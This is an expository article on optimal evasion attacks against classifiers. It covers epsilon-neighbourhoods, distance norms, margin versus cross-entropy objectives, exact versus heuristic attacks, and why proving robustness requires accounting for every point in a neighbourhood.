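# Optimal evasion attacks and the search of the epsilon-neighbourhood

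## Classifiers, perturbations and the epsilon-neighbourhood

An evasion attack changes an input slightly so that a trained classifier misclassifies it. The classifier might sort photographs by what they show, filter spam or flag malicious files. The attacker changes only the input, not the classifier, for instance by adding a few words to an email or a faint pattern to a photograph. Neural networks can misclassify an image after a change so slight that a person comparing it with the original sees no difference.

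An optimal evasion attack finds the most damaging change to an input within a fixed size limit. This matters because a claim that a classifier is robust covers every small change, including those nobody has tried. Finding the worst change is hard, and most published attacks find a damaging change that may not be the worst.

### From an input to a label

A classifier takes its input as a vector, a list of numbers. For a grey image, each number is the brightness of one pixel, usually scaled to between 0 and 1. A colour pixel takes three numbers, for red, green and blue. The classifier computes a score for each class, and the class with the highest score is the label. The softmax function turns the scores into positive numbers that add up to one, which people treat as probabilities. *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (Carlini and Wagner, 2016) sets out this notation, and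 much later work follows it.

Suppose a classifier gives a picture of a cat a score of 4 for cat, 3 for dog and 1 for horse. The margin is the score of the correct class minus the highest score of any other class, here 4 − 3 = 1. The classifier's label is right if the margin is positive and wrong if it is negative. In *Wild Patterns*, Biggio and Roli (2017) write the attacker's objective as the negative of the margin, so raising the objective lowers the margin.

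Attacks often use the cross-entropy loss instead of the margin. This loss is minus the logarithm of the softmax probability of the correct class. In the example, that probability is about 0.71 and the loss is about 0.35. Training adjusts the classifier's internal weights to make the loss small, while an attacker adjusts the input to make it large. A higher loss usually means a smaller margin, but not always. If the horse score rises from 1 to 2.9 and nothing else changes, the loss rises to 0.53 while the margin stays at 1. An attack can therefore increase the loss without getting closer to an error.

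The gradient of the loss with respect to the input gives, for each input value, how fast the loss rises as that value increases. An attacker can use it to choose which way to move each value. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, used it to explain why tiny changes can do so much harm. A linear score multiplies each input value by a weight and adds up the results, so its gradient is the list of weights. If the attacker moves every value by epsilon in the direction of its weight's sign, the score shifts by epsilon times the average size of a weight times the number of values. With 3,072 values, an average weight size of 0.1 and an epsilon of 0.03, the score shifts by about 9, though no value has moved by more than 0.03.

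For a linear two-class model, this is exactly the worst change of its size. Goodfellow and colleagues tested it on logistic regression, a linear classifier, trained to distinguish handwritten 3s from 7s. Changing each pixel by up to 0.25 raised the error rate from 1.6% to 99%.

### ReLU networks as many linear pieces

Many neural networks are piecewise linear. The most common non-linear unit, the ReLU, computes max(0, z), which leaves positive numbers unchanged and replaces negative ones with zero. A ReLU network alternates weighted sums with layers of these units. As long as no ReLU switches between passing its input through and outputting zero, the network behaves as a linear function plus a constant.

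Stargalla, Hertrich and Reichman (2025), in *The Computational Complexity of Counting Linear Regions in ReLU Neural Networks*, work through a small network with two inputs, x and y, and six ReLUs that computes max(−y, min(0, −x)). At the point (1, 2) the output is −x, so the gradient with respect to y is zero. At (2, 1), on the other side of the line y = x, one ReLU has switched off and the output is −y, which depends only on y. A gradient that an attacker computes on one linear piece can therefore be quite wrong for the neighbouring piece.

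Six switches allow 64 combinations of on and off, but this network has only 7 of them. A network with n ReLUs has at most 2<sup>n</sup> linear regions, a bound that *On the Number of Linear Regions of Convolutional Neural Networks* (2020) describes as trivial. Gaines and Bi (2026) write in *Characterizing the Discrete Geometry of ReLU Networks* that the regions are flat-sided shapes that fill the input space without gaps, and that their number grows exponentially with the number of inputs. They proved that a region in a fully connected network has on average at most twice as many neighbours as there are inputs, which still allows an average of about 6,000 neighbours when the input is a small colour picture.

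Real networks seem to have far fewer linear regions than the exponential maximum. *Complexity of Linear Regions in Deep Networks* (2019) proves that, before training, the average number of regions along a straight line grows only in proportion to the number of units, and its experiments suggest that training does not change this much. But a line covers very little of a space with thousands of dimensions, and Gaines and Bi still describe computing the full set of regions as intractable for most networks.

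### Measuring the size of a change

Finding the worst small change to an input requires a definition of "small", and researchers mostly use four distances to define it. Changing the input (0.5, 0.2, 0.9) to (0.8, 0.2, 0.5), for example, changes its three numbers by 0.3, 0 and −0.4.

| Distance | What it measures | Value here |
|---|---|---|
| L0 | how many numbers changed | 2 |
| L1 | the sizes of the changes, added up | 0.7 |
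| L2 | ordinary straight-line distance | 0.5 |
| L-infinity | the largest single change | 0.4 |

The choice of distance affects how the attack changes the image. An L-infinity limit lets the attacker change every pixel a little, while an L0 limit lets the attacker change a few pixels by any amount. Under an L1 limit, the attack puts most of its change into a few pixels, an effect Biggio and Roli compare to salt-and-pepper noise. For colour images, Carlini and Wagner count L0 in whole pixels, so changing a pixel's red, green and blue values counts as one change.

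The epsilon-neighbourhood of a sample (one input with its correct label) is the set of all valid inputs within distance epsilon of it. With L-infinity and an epsilon of 0.2, the three-number input above has a neighbourhood in which the first number runs from 0.3 to 0.7, the second from 0 to 0.4, and the third from 0.7 to 1 (not 1.1, because no pixel can be brighter than 1). An L-infinity neighbourhood is therefore always a box, which makes it convenient to search. An adversarial example is any point in the neighbourhood that the classifier gets wrong.

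Validity can be stricter for inputs other than images. An attacker who disguises a malicious PDF file can easily add objects to it but can hardly remove any without corrupting it. If the classifier uses keyword counts, an input is valid only if none of its counts is lower than the original's.

### MNIST, CIFAR-10 and the usual values of epsilon

Most measurements of attacks use two old, small image datasets. MNIST contains greyscale handwritten digits of 28 by 28 pixels, so each input has 784 numbers. CIFAR-10 contains colour pictures of 32 by 32 pixels in ten classes, such as cat, ship and truck, and each input has 3,072 numbers. Today's image models handle far larger pictures, but small ones keep searches that need a lot of computation practical.

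The standard setting on CIFAR-10 is L-infinity with an epsilon of 8/255, or about 0.031. Image files usually store each value as one of 256 levels, so this epsilon allows each value to change by up to eight levels in either direction. Researchers allow much larger changes on MNIST. Goodfellow and colleagues used an epsilon of 0.25, on the grounds that MNIST pixels are nearly all either ink or no ink, and people can easily read the altered digits.

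A value of epsilon is meaningful only if the distance measure is specified. If an attack changes each of the 3,072 numbers in a CIFAR-10 image by 8/255, the L-infinity distance is 0.031, the L2 distance is about 1.7 and the L1 distance is about 96.

### Small distance and unchanged appearance

The limit on distance replaces a check of whether a person would still give the picture the same label. That check would need a human judge for every candidate, and *Provably Adversarially Robust Nearest Prototype Classifiers* (2022) calls the usual ball a proxy for such a judge.

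Pixel distance is a rough proxy for how similar two pictures look to people. *Is current research on adversarial robustness addressing the right problem?* (2022) points out that a slight rotation leaves a picture looking the same but moves it far in pixel distance, while some changes that are small in pixel distance are easy to see. The behavioural study in *Should Adversarial Attacks Use Pixel p-Norm?* (2019) found that no pixel p-norm fits human perception. The same work surveyed 32 papers and found that 27 used these distances in attacks, half of them because other papers did.

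Even at a fixed epsilon, the visibility of a perturbation depends on the images and the attack. In *Analyzing Physical Adversarial Example Threats to Machine Learning in Election Systems* (2026), a panel of six election-security experts voted for 16/255 as the imperceptible L-infinity setting. Yet at the same value, volunteers in *An h-space Based Adversarial Attack for Protection Against Few-shot Personalization* (2025) picked out the altered face 88.3% of the time. In *Pushing the Frontier of Black-Box LVLM Attacks via Fine-Grained Detail Targeting* (2026), ten people picked the 20 most suspicious of 40 images, all altered within a limit of 16. They picked 84% of the images from one attack and about 30% of those from another.

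Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, attacked their best CIFAR-10 model at 8/255, and it misclassified 2,629 of the 10,000 test images. Three people and GPT-4 then tried to label the altered versions of those 2,629 images. By the study's criteria, 727 no longer fitted their original label, and some clearly looked like another class. The three people all belonged to the research team, so the figure is rough. If it is anywhere near right, a good part of this model's measured error comes from how researchers define the neighbourhood rather than from the model. This doesn't affect the search itself, because finding the worst point in the neighbourhood is a mathematical problem once the distance and epsilon are fixed.

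### What the attacker knows, and where the problem came from

Evasion happens after training. In a poisoning attack, which is a separate subject, the attacker tampers with the training data so that the trained classifier is faulty.

Evasion attackers differ in what they know about the model. An attacker with full knowledge, or white-box access, has the weights and can compute gradients directly. An attacker with query access, or black-box access, can only submit inputs and observe the labels or scores returned. In between, an attacker can train a substitute model on similar data, attack that, and hope the attack also works on the original. Biggio and Roli recommend assuming full knowledge for worst-case evaluation, which makes sense because a defence that depends on the attacker's ignorance may fail once the attacker learns more.

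The earliest evasion attacks targeted spam filters. In 2004 Nilesh Dalvi and colleagues, followed shortly by Daniel Lowd and Christopher Meek, showed that a few well-chosen word changes could get spam past a linear filter while leaving the message readable. For a while researchers hoped that non-linear classifiers would hold up better. In 2013 Nedim Šrndić and Pavel Laskov reported that their most aggressive evasion strategy got only 0.025% of malicious PDF files past one such classifier, and they credited its non-linearity. Biggio and Roli reject that explanation. They argue that the attack suited linear classifiers and was too simple to fool a non-linear one.

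Šrndić and Laskov themselves co-authored the paper that overturned the idea. *Evasion attacks against machine learning at test time* (Biggio, Corona and colleagues, 2017), a 2013 conference paper that went online later, treats evasion as an optimisation problem. The aim is to find the input that the classifier most confidently labels legitimate, within a maximum distance of the original. The attack follows the gradient step by step and pulls the point back whenever it leaves the permitted distance, much as the now-standard attack PGD does. In one demonstration, the classifier labelled an altered MNIST 3 as a 7, with an L1 limit of about 19.6.

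Christian Szegedy and colleagues found the problem in deep networks at about the same time, while trying to understand what such networks learn. They searched for the smallest change to an image that would alter its label, and expected it to affect the object or its background in a meaningful way. Instead, the changes were almost invisible. It was their work that drew wide attention to the problem.

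Neither group's method was guaranteed to find the global maximum, the highest point in the whole neighbourhood. A search that follows the gradient can stop at a local maximum, a point that no small step improves, or stall where the gradient is close to zero. When Biggio and colleagues attacked PDF detectors, the neural networks' gradient was close to zero around most of the malicious files, so the attack stopped after a few steps and the networks at first looked much more robust than the other classifiers. When they added a term that drew the search towards known legitimate files, many more malicious files got past the neural networks under the same limits on distance.

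## What it means for an attack to be optimal

Let N(x) be the epsilon-neighbourhood of a sample x with correct label y, and let L(x′, y) be the classifier's loss at a point x′. An attack on x is optimal if it returns a point z in N(x) where the loss is highest, meaning that L(z, y) ≥ L(x′, y) for every x′ in N(x). A gradient search compares a point only with others a small step away, so the attacks of 2013 could stop early with no sign that a point with higher loss lay elsewhere.

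Which point is worst depends on the loss. The simplest loss is 1 where the classifier is wrong and 0 where it is right. Under this loss, all misclassified points in the neighbourhood are equally optimal, and if there are none, every point is, including the original sample. Biggio and colleagues instead looked for the most confident error, because if an attack only just crosses the decision boundary, a defender can undo it by moving the threshold a little. Finding any error is enough to measure how often a classifier can fail.

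### From one sample to a test set

Researchers usually report one figure for a whole test set. The worst-case error is the share of samples whose epsilon-neighbourhood contains at least one misclassified point, and robust accuracy is one minus that share.

If the attacker can change each sample separately, attacking each sample optimally also gives the largest error over the test set. The number of errors is a sum with one term per sample, and each term depends only on the change to its own sample, so maximizing every term maximizes the sum. Perdomo and Singer (2019) use this in *Robust Attacks against Multiple Classifiers* to reduce an attack on a data set to attacks on single points.

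This no longer holds when the attacker must apply the same change to every sample, such as a fixed pattern added to all images. For example, a classifier might label numbers below 0.5 "low" and numbers above it "high", with samples 0.45 (low) and 0.55 (high) and an epsilon of 0.1. An attacker who treats the samples separately can raise the first to 0.55 and lower the second to 0.45, causing two errors. A shared upward shift can cause an error only on the first sample, and a shared downward shift only on the second, so the best shared attack causes one error. Both terms of the sum now depend on the same shift, and no single shift maximises both.

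A single change applied to every input, usually called a universal adversarial perturbation, can never do better than changes chosen separately for each input, because an attacker choosing separately could always pick the same change each time. Dohmatob (2020), in *Classifier-independent Lower-Bounds for Adversarial Robustness*, calls such a perturbation "doubly" universal if the same small vector also works against every classifier, on some share of the samples.

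### When the highest loss is not an error

The error count has no useful gradient for a search to follow, because it stays constant until the label flips. Attackers therefore usually maximise a surrogate loss, a smooth quantity such as cross-entropy, instead. However, the point that maximises the surrogate can differ from the point that maximises the error count.

Here are two points that might lie in the same neighbourhood, with the probabilities a classifier gives to three classes. The first class is correct.

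| Probabilities | Cross-entropy | Margin | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.40, 0.30, 0.30 | 0.92 | 0.29 | right |
| 0.45, 0.50, 0.05 | 0.80 | −0.11 | wrong |

The margin is a difference of scores, which under softmax equals the logarithm of the ratio of the two probabilities. An attacker who maximises cross-entropy chooses the point with the higher loss, 0.92, and misses the one that is misclassified.

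Cross-entropy depends only on the probability of the correct class, while an error occurs when another class has a higher probability. If the correct class has a probability above 1/2, no other class can have a higher one. If its probability is below 1/K, where K is the number of classes, the others average more than 1/K, so at least one must be higher. Between these values, whether there is an error depends on how the remaining probability is divided. This range covers losses from 0.69 to 1.10 for three classes, up to 2.30 for ten, and up to 6.91 for a thousand. With two classes, 1/K equals 1/2, so the loss alone determines whether there is an error.

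Robey, Pappas and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Training Should Be Cast as a Non-Zero-Sum Game*, trace the problem to attackers' use of cross-entropy, a loss carried over from training. Suitably scaled, cross-entropy is an upper bound on the number of errors, so reducing it during training lowers that bound. An attacker increases the loss instead, but raising an upper bound on the number of errors need not produce more errors.

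The mismatch occurs even in a linear classifier, so it does not depend on the complexity of neural networks. Robey and colleagues give an example with two inputs and three classes, whose scores are −x₂, −x₁ and x₁. The sample is (0, −1), the first class is correct, and the attacker may move the point by an L2 distance of up to 0.8. The highest cross-entropy in this neighbourhood is 0.97, at (0, −0.2), where the scores are 0.2, 0 and 0 and the classifier is still right. At (0.57, −0.43) the loss is only 0.92, but the scores are 0.43, −0.57 and 0.57, so the classifier wrongly picks the third class. Even a perfect search for the highest cross-entropy would miss this error, and the sample would be counted as safe.

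Searching for the lowest margin avoids this. The classifier is wrong wherever the margin is negative, so if the lowest margin in the neighbourhood is negative, the attacker has found an error, and if it is positive, the neighbourhood contains no errors. Robey and colleagues prove this for any classifier. They also split the search by class. For each wrong class, the attacker looks for the point that minimises the correct class's score minus that class's score. The lowest result over all the wrong classes is the lowest margin. With ten classes, this takes nine searches per sample.

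The guarantee covers only the true minimum, and a gradient search can get stuck when its loss is the margin, just as it can with cross-entropy. But the choice of loss seems to matter in practice. Robey and colleagues attacked a CIFAR-10 network that had been trained to resist attacks, using the standard epsilon of 8/255. Ten gradient steps on cross-entropy reduced its accuracy to 46.7%, and 40 steps reduced it to 45.9%. Ten steps on the margin reduced it to 43.6%. The margin attack also ran a separate search for each wrong class, so the three-point difference after ten steps can't be attributed to the loss alone.

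### The distance to the nearest error

An attacker can also look for the misclassified point nearest to a sample. The distance to that point is the minimum adversarial distance. *Computational Asymmetries in Robust Classification* (Marro and Lombardi, 2023) defines an attack as a procedure that looks for the closest input to which the classifier gives a different label than it gives the sample. If the classifier labels the sample correctly, this is the same as looking for the nearest misclassified point. If it labels the sample incorrectly, the nearest misclassified point is the sample itself and the minimum adversarial distance is zero.

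A sample's epsilon-neighbourhood contains an adversarial example exactly when the sample's minimum adversarial distance is no larger than epsilon. This distance therefore determines, for every epsilon, whether the neighbourhood contains one, and the distances for a whole test set give the full curve of worst-case error against epsilon.

Conversely, an attacker can find the minimum adversarial distance by binary search, using a program that only determines whether the neighbourhood for a given epsilon contains an error. Since a larger neighbourhood contains every smaller one, the program's answer changes from no to yes just once as epsilon grows, at that minimum distance. The attacker starts with an interval where the answer is no at the lower end and yes at the upper end, tests the middle, and keeps the half where the answer changes. Ten tests shrink the interval about a thousandfold. If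 images store each value as one of 256 levels, the L-infinity distances between them are all multiples of 1/255, and eight tests find the exact minimum.

The two formulations give the same answer about whether an error exists, but they usually return different points. A minimum-distance attack stops at the boundary, where the margin is close to zero, and Biggio and colleagues thought such points were too easy to undo. An attack that minimises the margin uses as much of the allowed distance as it needs to make the margin as low as possible.

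Marro and Lombardi call an attack exact if it solves the minimum-distance problem to optimality or, for a fixed epsilon, if it succeeds whenever an adversarial example exists. All other attacks are heuristic. Anyone can verify a success from either kind by running the classifier on the altered input and checking that the label is wrong. But a failure shows that no adversarial example exists only if the attack is exact, because a heuristic attack may have missed one. An attack that beats every other known attack may still be heuristic, since they may all miss the same adversarial example.

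Binary search has the same weakness. If it uses a heuristic attack to check whether an adversarial example exists within a given distance, the attack may miss one that does, so the search gives only an upper bound on the minimum adversarial distance.

### The exact answer for a linear classifier

For a linear classifier, an exact attack can be computed in one line of arithmetic. Let the score be w·x + b, the weighted sum of the inputs plus a constant, and suppose the classifier is right when the score is positive. If w = (2, −1, 0.5), x = (0.3, 0.4, 0.2) and b = 0, the score is 0.6 − 0.4 + 0.1 = 0.3.

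If the attacker adds a change d to the input x, the score changes by w·d, whatever x is. The worst change is therefore the one that makes w·d as low as possible within the distance limit epsilon, which is 0.1 here.

Under an L-infinity limit, the worst change moves every input by the full 0.1 against the sign of its weight, as in the attack Goodfellow and colleagues used. This lowers the score by 0.1 × (2 + 1 + 0.5) = 0.35, to −0.05, so the classifier makes an error.

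An L2 limit bounds the length of d. For a given length, w·d is lowest when d points directly away from w, and at the limit this lowers the score by 0.1 times the length of w. The length of w is √(4 + 1 + 0.25), or about 2.29, so the score falls by about 0.23 and stays positive at about 0.07. No other change within the limit lowers the score further, which proves that the L2 neighbourhood contains no error.

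An L1 limit caps the total size of the changes across all inputs, so the attacker does best to make the full allowed change to the input with the largest weight.

| Limit of 0.1 under | Worst point | Fall in score | Score left | Minimum adversarial distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| L-infinity | (0.2, 0.5, 0.1) | 0.35 | −0.05 | 0.086 |
| L2 | (0.21, 0.44, 0.18) | 0.23 | 0.07 | 0.131 |
| L1 | (0.2, 0.4, 0.2) | 0.20 | 0.10 | 0.150 |

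The fall is always epsilon times the dual norm of w, which is a measure of w's size. For L-infinity, the dual norm is the sum of the weights' absolute values. For L2 it is the length of w, and for L1 it is the largest absolute value among the weights. Bhagoji, Cullina and Mittal (2019), in *Lower Bounds on Adversarial Robustness from Optimal Transport*, use the resulting test that a linear classifier stays right under attack if its score is larger than epsilon times the dual norm. Dividing the score by the dual norm gives the last column of the table. Binary search would converge on the same L-infinity value, with a "yes" at 0.1, a "no" at 0.05, a "no" at 0.075, a "yes" at 0.0875, and so on.

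The range of valid inputs can limit how far an attacker can change each one. If the first input were 0.05 instead of 0.3, it could fall by only 0.05 before reaching zero. Under L-infinity, this doesn't affect the other inputs, so the attacker can still treat each one separately. Under L2, the attacker would have to redistribute the unused budget among the other inputs.

Without such limits, the worst change depends only on w and the distance measure, so the same change is optimal for every sample of a class. A shared perturbation is then as effective as one computed for each sample, unless it has to work on both classes, which need opposite changes.

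With more than two classes, the attacker repeats the calculation for each wrong class, using the correct class's weights minus the wrong class's. In Robey and colleagues' three-class example, the correct score minus the third is −x₁ − x₂, which starts at 1. The weights (−1, −1) have length 1.41, so the attacker can lower this difference by 0.8 × 1.41 = 1.13, to −0.13, which produces the error that maximizing cross-entropy failed to find.

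In a ReLU network the formula is exact only if the whole neighbourhood lies on one linear piece.

### Attacking several classifiers at once

Everything so far assumes that the attacker knows which classifier will receive the altered input. A defender might instead choose at random among several classifiers. For this case, Perdomo and Singer define an optimal attack as one that maximizes the smallest error rate among the classifiers.

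An optimal attack may have to be random when the defender can choose between classifiers. For example, suppose a sample lies at 0.3 on a line and epsilon is 0.1. Classifier A misclassifies the sample if it moves above 0.35, and classifier B does if it moves below 0.25. No single change causes both to err, so for any fixed change the defender can choose a classifier that makes no error. If the attacker instead moves the sample to 0.2 or 0.4 with equal probability, each classifier errs half the time. The defender can do no better than choose between A and B with equal probability, which limits any attack to a success rate of one half.

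This pair of strategies is an equilibrium of a zero-sum game, in which one side's gain is the other's loss. At equilibrium, neither side can improve by changing only its own strategy. If some point in the neighbourhood fools every classifier, the attacker can use that point every time instead of choosing at random. Perdomo and Singer report that such a point often existed in their experiments.

They compute the equilibrium with a standard method called multiplicative weights:

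1. Give every classifier the same weight.
2. Find the single change that causes the most error against the weighted mixture.
3. Lower the weight of each classifier that this change fools, and go back to step 2.
4. After enough rounds, attack by picking one of the collected changes at random.

In the example on the line, an attacker who starts by moving the sample to 0.4 fools A, so A loses weight. The best reply to the new mixture is 0.2, which fools B. The attacks then alternate, and the mixture approaches equal weights on A and B. For n classifiers, the number of rounds needed to get within δ of the equilibrium grows as ln n / δ².

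Step 2 is the hard part. If there are n classifiers and k labels, the input space divides into at most kⁿ regions within which no classifier changes its label. This bound grows exponentially with the number of classifiers, and five classifiers with ten labels can produce up to 100,000 regions. The attacker needs to check only one reachable point from each region. For linear classifiers the regions are convex, so standard optimisation finds such a point or shows that none exists. For neural networks the regions are not convex, so Perdomo and Singer use gradient search, which does not guarantee an optimal attack.

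### Attacking every possible classifier

The attacker can also plan for any possible classifier. If two samples with different labels have overlapping neighbourhoods, the attacker can move both to the same point. Any label a classifier gives that point will be wrong for at least one of the samples. Bhagoji and colleagues base their two-class theory on this observation. Under the usual distances, two neighbourhoods overlap when the samples are at most twice epsilon apart.

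Take four samples on a line: red at 0.1 and 0.5, blue at 0.4 and 0.8.

With an epsilon of 0.04, no red neighbourhood touches a blue one. A classifier that switches label three times along the line gets every point right, and no perturbation within epsilon can cause an error.

With an epsilon of 0.1, the attacker can move two samples to the same point if they are at most 0.2 apart. Only the red sample at 0.5 and the blue one at 0.4 are that close, so the attacker moves both to 0.45. Every classifier then misclassifies at least one of the four samples. A classifier that labels points below 0.65 red and points above it blue misclassifies exactly one.

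With an epsilon of 0.2, samples up to 0.4 apart can be moved to the same point. The optimal attack moves red 0.1 and blue 0.4 to 0.25, and red 0.5 and blue 0.8 to 0.65. This forces two errors in four, which is no better than guessing. Pairing the closest two samples again would leave red 0.1 and blue 0.8, which are too far apart to pair.

Finding the best attack therefore means making as many red-blue pairs as possible without using a sample twice. This problem is called maximum matching, and fast algorithms solve it exactly. When the classes are the same size, the lowest error that any classifier can achieve is the number of pairs divided by the number of samples. Bhagoji and colleagues prove a general version of this result using optimal transport, the theory of moving one distribution onto another at the least cost. They also show that some classifier always achieves this lowest error.

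Dohmatob arrives at the same matching, with each pair of samples moved to their midpoint. His epsilon is the distance between the two samples, so it is twice the epsilon used here. He warns that although the matching is exact for the samples in hand, an attacker may need a number of samples that grows exponentially with the number of inputs to estimate the optimum for the whole population.

Bhagoji and colleagues solve the problem for the whole population in one idealised case, where the two classes follow bell curves of the same shape centred at opposite points. The optimal attack shifts every sample of a class by the same vector towards the other class, and the best defence is a linear classifier. Suppose the centres are (2, 0.3) and (−2, −0.3), each input has a standard deviation of 1, and the L-infinity limit is 0.5. The attack moves the centres to (1.5, 0) and (−1.5, 0). The second input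 helped separate the classes before the attack but no longer does, because each centre was only 0.3 from the midpoint on that input, which is within the limit. The lowest possible error rate rises from 2.2% to 6.7%.

With three classes, the lowest achievable error depends on more than which pairs of samples the attacker can bring together. Dai, Ding and colleagues (2023), in *Characterizing the Optimal 0-1 Loss for Multi-class Classification...*, compare two cases with one equally likely sample from each class. If the attacker can bring all three samples to one point, the best classifier is wrong two times in three. If the attacker can bring any two samples to one point but not all three, a classifier that tosses a coin between the two possible labels at each meeting point is wrong only half the time. The second case can arise under L2, where neighbourhoods are round, but not under L-infinity,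 where box-shaped neighbourhoods always share a point if every pair overlaps.

The optimal error can also jump when the classes move only slightly. *Statistical Inference for Adversarial Training* (2026) describes three classes that the attacker can only just bring to a common point, which gives an optimal error of 2/3. If the third class is any further away, the optimal error drops to 1/3.

The choice of loss also matters. García Trillos and García Trillos (2025), in *Lower Bounds on Adversarial Robustness for Multiclass Classification with General Loss Functions*, extend the theory from counting errors to cross-entropy and other losses. When the attacker can make three equally common classes indistinguishable, the best classifier gives each a probability of one third, which gives a cross-entropy of 1.10. Even on 200 MNIST digits, their solver failed to finish for cross-entropy at large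 L-infinity limits.

On real images, the best possible classifier does far better than trained ones. Dai and colleagues took 1,000 CIFAR-10 pictures each of planes, birds and ships and computed the lowest possible error under L2 attacks. At an epsilon where this was close to zero, a network trained to resist attacks had an error of about 0.6, not much better than the 0.67 from labelling every picture a plane. The network's true error may be higher, because the attack they used maximises cross-entropy and can miss errors.

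The comparison is a little unfair. An optimum near zero means that the neighbourhoods of pictures from different classes rarely overlap, so a classifier that had memorised these 3,000 pictures could label nearly all of them correctly under attack. This doesn't show that a classifier could do as well on new pictures.

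## Why every point in the neighbourhood has to be accounted for

An attacker can stop searching a sample's epsilon-neighbourhood after finding one misclassified point, because that point proves that an attack on the sample can succeed. A proof that no such point exists has to cover every point in the neighbourhood. In Marro and Lombardi's logical formulation, an attack requires that a point with a different label exists, while robustness requires that all points have the same label.

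To show that a point is the worst in the neighbourhood, an attacker has to rule out a higher loss at every other point. An attacker who has only found an error doesn't know whether it is the most confident error or the nearest one.

| Claim about one sample | What proves it | What refutes it |
|---|---|---|
| An adversarial example exists | one misclassified point | correct labels at all points |
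| No adversarial example exists | correct labels at all points | one misclassified point |
| Point z has the highest loss | no higher loss at any point | one point with a higher loss |
| The nearest error is at distance r | an error at r and correct labels at all nearer points | one nearer error |

Finding a model's exact worst-case error on a test set requires accounting for the whole neighbourhood of each sample where an attack found nothing. Bartoldson and colleagues, for example, found errors on 2,629 of 10,000 images, so their model's worst-case error is at least 26.29%. The other 7,371 images may be safe, or the attack may have missed an adversarial example.

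An annual competition tests neural-network verifiers, the programs that try to prove such claims. According to Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, the right answers are generally not known in advance. If two programs disagree, the one that reports a violation must supply a counterexample, which the organisers check by running the network on it. Rounding complicates this check, because different software can give different labels to a point very close to the boundary. In 2026, a counterexample that violated the property only within a tolerance of 0.0001 still earned full points, but it could not overturn another program's proof.

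A false claim that no error exists can be very hard to expose. In the 2023 competition, a verifier called Marabou reported a proof for every case in one set, and no entrant could find a counterexample to any of them. The proofs later turned out to be unsound. In *SoundnessBench*, Zhou, Shen and colleagues (2024) responded by building test cases with known errors. They trained 26 small networks, with 10 to 75 input values each, to misclassify chosen points and resist attacks everywhere else. They kept 206 planted errors that strong attacks, including PGD with 1,000 restarts and 5,000 steps, could not find. Three well-known verifiers declared some of the neighbourhoods containing these errors to be error-free. Two of the three relied on the same library, which computed wrong bounds for some networks.

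Zhou and colleagues showed that a very thorough search can fail with as few as ten inputs. Because they hid the errors on purpose, their results don't measure how often attacks miss errors in ordinary networks.

### Counting the points

Each value in an image has only 256 possible levels, so a neighbourhood contains a finite number of images and a program could in principle try them all. For CIFAR-10 at 8/255, each of the 3,072 values can stay the same or move by as many as eight levels in either direction. That gives at most 17 options per value and at most 17<sup>3072</sup> images in the neighbourhood, a number with about 3,780 digits.

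| Input | Values | Epsilon | Options per value | Images, at most |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 784 | 0.25 | 127 | about 10<sup>1,649</sup> |
| CIFAR-10 | 3,072 | 8/255 | 17 | about 10<sup>3,780</sup> |
| Colour photograph, 224 by 224 pixels | 150,528 | 4/255 | 9 | about 10<sup>143,640</sup> |

These counts are upper limits, because a value close to black or white can change less in one direction. The third row is a common input size for ImageNet, a large collection of photographs. A computer that had tested 10<sup>18</sup> images a second since the Big Bang would have tested fewer than 10<sup>36</sup> by now. Shrinking epsilon doesn't help much, since even at 1/255 a CIFAR-10 neighbourhood can contain about 10<sup>1,466</sup> images.

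### Accounting for points without visiting them

If the classifier could be any function, a program would have to check every point to rule out an error. After it has checked a million points and found no error, the classifier could still be a function that has the same values at those points and an error somewhere else. With real-valued inputs, infinitely many points remain after any finite number of evaluations, so no finite number is enough. *High Dimensional Optimization through the Lens of Machine Learning* (2021) makes this argument for minimising a loss and concludes that a search has to start from some assumption about the function.

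The right assumption lets a program account for points it never visits. For a linear classifier, one line of arithmetic covers the whole neighbourhood.

Convexity is a weaker assumption than linearity. A function is convex if its value at a weighted average of points is never more than the same weighted average of its values at those points. The cross-entropy loss of a linear classifier is convex in the input. Every point in an L-infinity neighbourhood is a weighted average of the box's corners, so a convex loss reaches its maximum over the box at a corner. The attacker therefore only has to check the corners, where every input value has moved as far as it can. But a box in d dimensions has 2<sup>d</sup> corners, which is about 10<sup>236</sup> for MNIST and 10<sup>925</sup> for CIFAR-10. With two classes and a linear score, the signs of the weights identify the worst corner directly, but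 convexity alone does not identify it.

ReLU networks are not convex in general, so their worst point can lie well inside the box. Take a network with one input x and this margin:

1 − 40·max(0, x − 0.55) + 80·max(0, x − 0.6) − 40·max(0, x − 0.65)

Suppose the sample is 0.5 and epsilon is 0.2, so the neighbourhood runs from 0.3 to 0.7. The margin is 1 at the sample and at both ends. It dips between 0.55 and 0.65, reaching −1 at 0.6, and the network is wrong between 0.575 and 0.625. Checking the two ends would miss this error. A gradient search that starts at the sample would also miss it, because the margin is flat there and the gradient is zero.

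The problem is easy once we know where the ReLUs switch. They switch at 0.55, 0.6 and 0.65, and the margin is a straight line between switches, so its lowest value must be at one of these three points or at an end of the neighbourhood. Evaluating the margin at those five points therefore accounts for every point. Branch and bound, the main exact method for larger networks, also rules out whole regions at once, but the problem is NP-hard and no known algorithm is fast on every network.

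### How many checks a Lipschitz bound requires

A program may be given only a bound on how quickly the margin can change. A function has Lipschitz constant L if moving the input by a distance r changes its value by at most L times r. If the margin has Lipschitz constant L and equals m at some point, where m is positive, it stays positive at every point closer than m/L. Under L-infinity distance, checking that point therefore rules out errors in a cube that extends m/L in each direction.

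The neighbourhood extends epsilon in each direction, so about epsilon × L/m of these cubes fit along each side. If the margin is about m at every point the program checks, covering the whole d-dimensional neighbourhood takes about (epsilon × L/m)<sup>d</sup> checks.

In the example with three ReLUs, the steepest slope is 40 and the margin at the sample is 1. A check that returns a margin of 1 rules out errors within 1/40 = 0.025 on either side, so covering the neighbourhood takes 0.2 × 40 = 8 checks, at 0.325, 0.375 and so on up to 0.675. Six of them return 1. The checks at 0.575 and 0.625 return 0, which rules out nothing, so the program has to search more closely around those two points.

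A ratio of 8 is manageable with one input, but a ratio of 2 is infeasible with many, because it takes two checks for one input, 1,024 for ten inputs and about 10<sup>236</sup> for the 784 inputs of MNIST. If the ratio is below 1, a single check at the sample covers the whole neighbourhood, however many inputs there are. A slightly better bound on L can therefore make an impossible search trivial.

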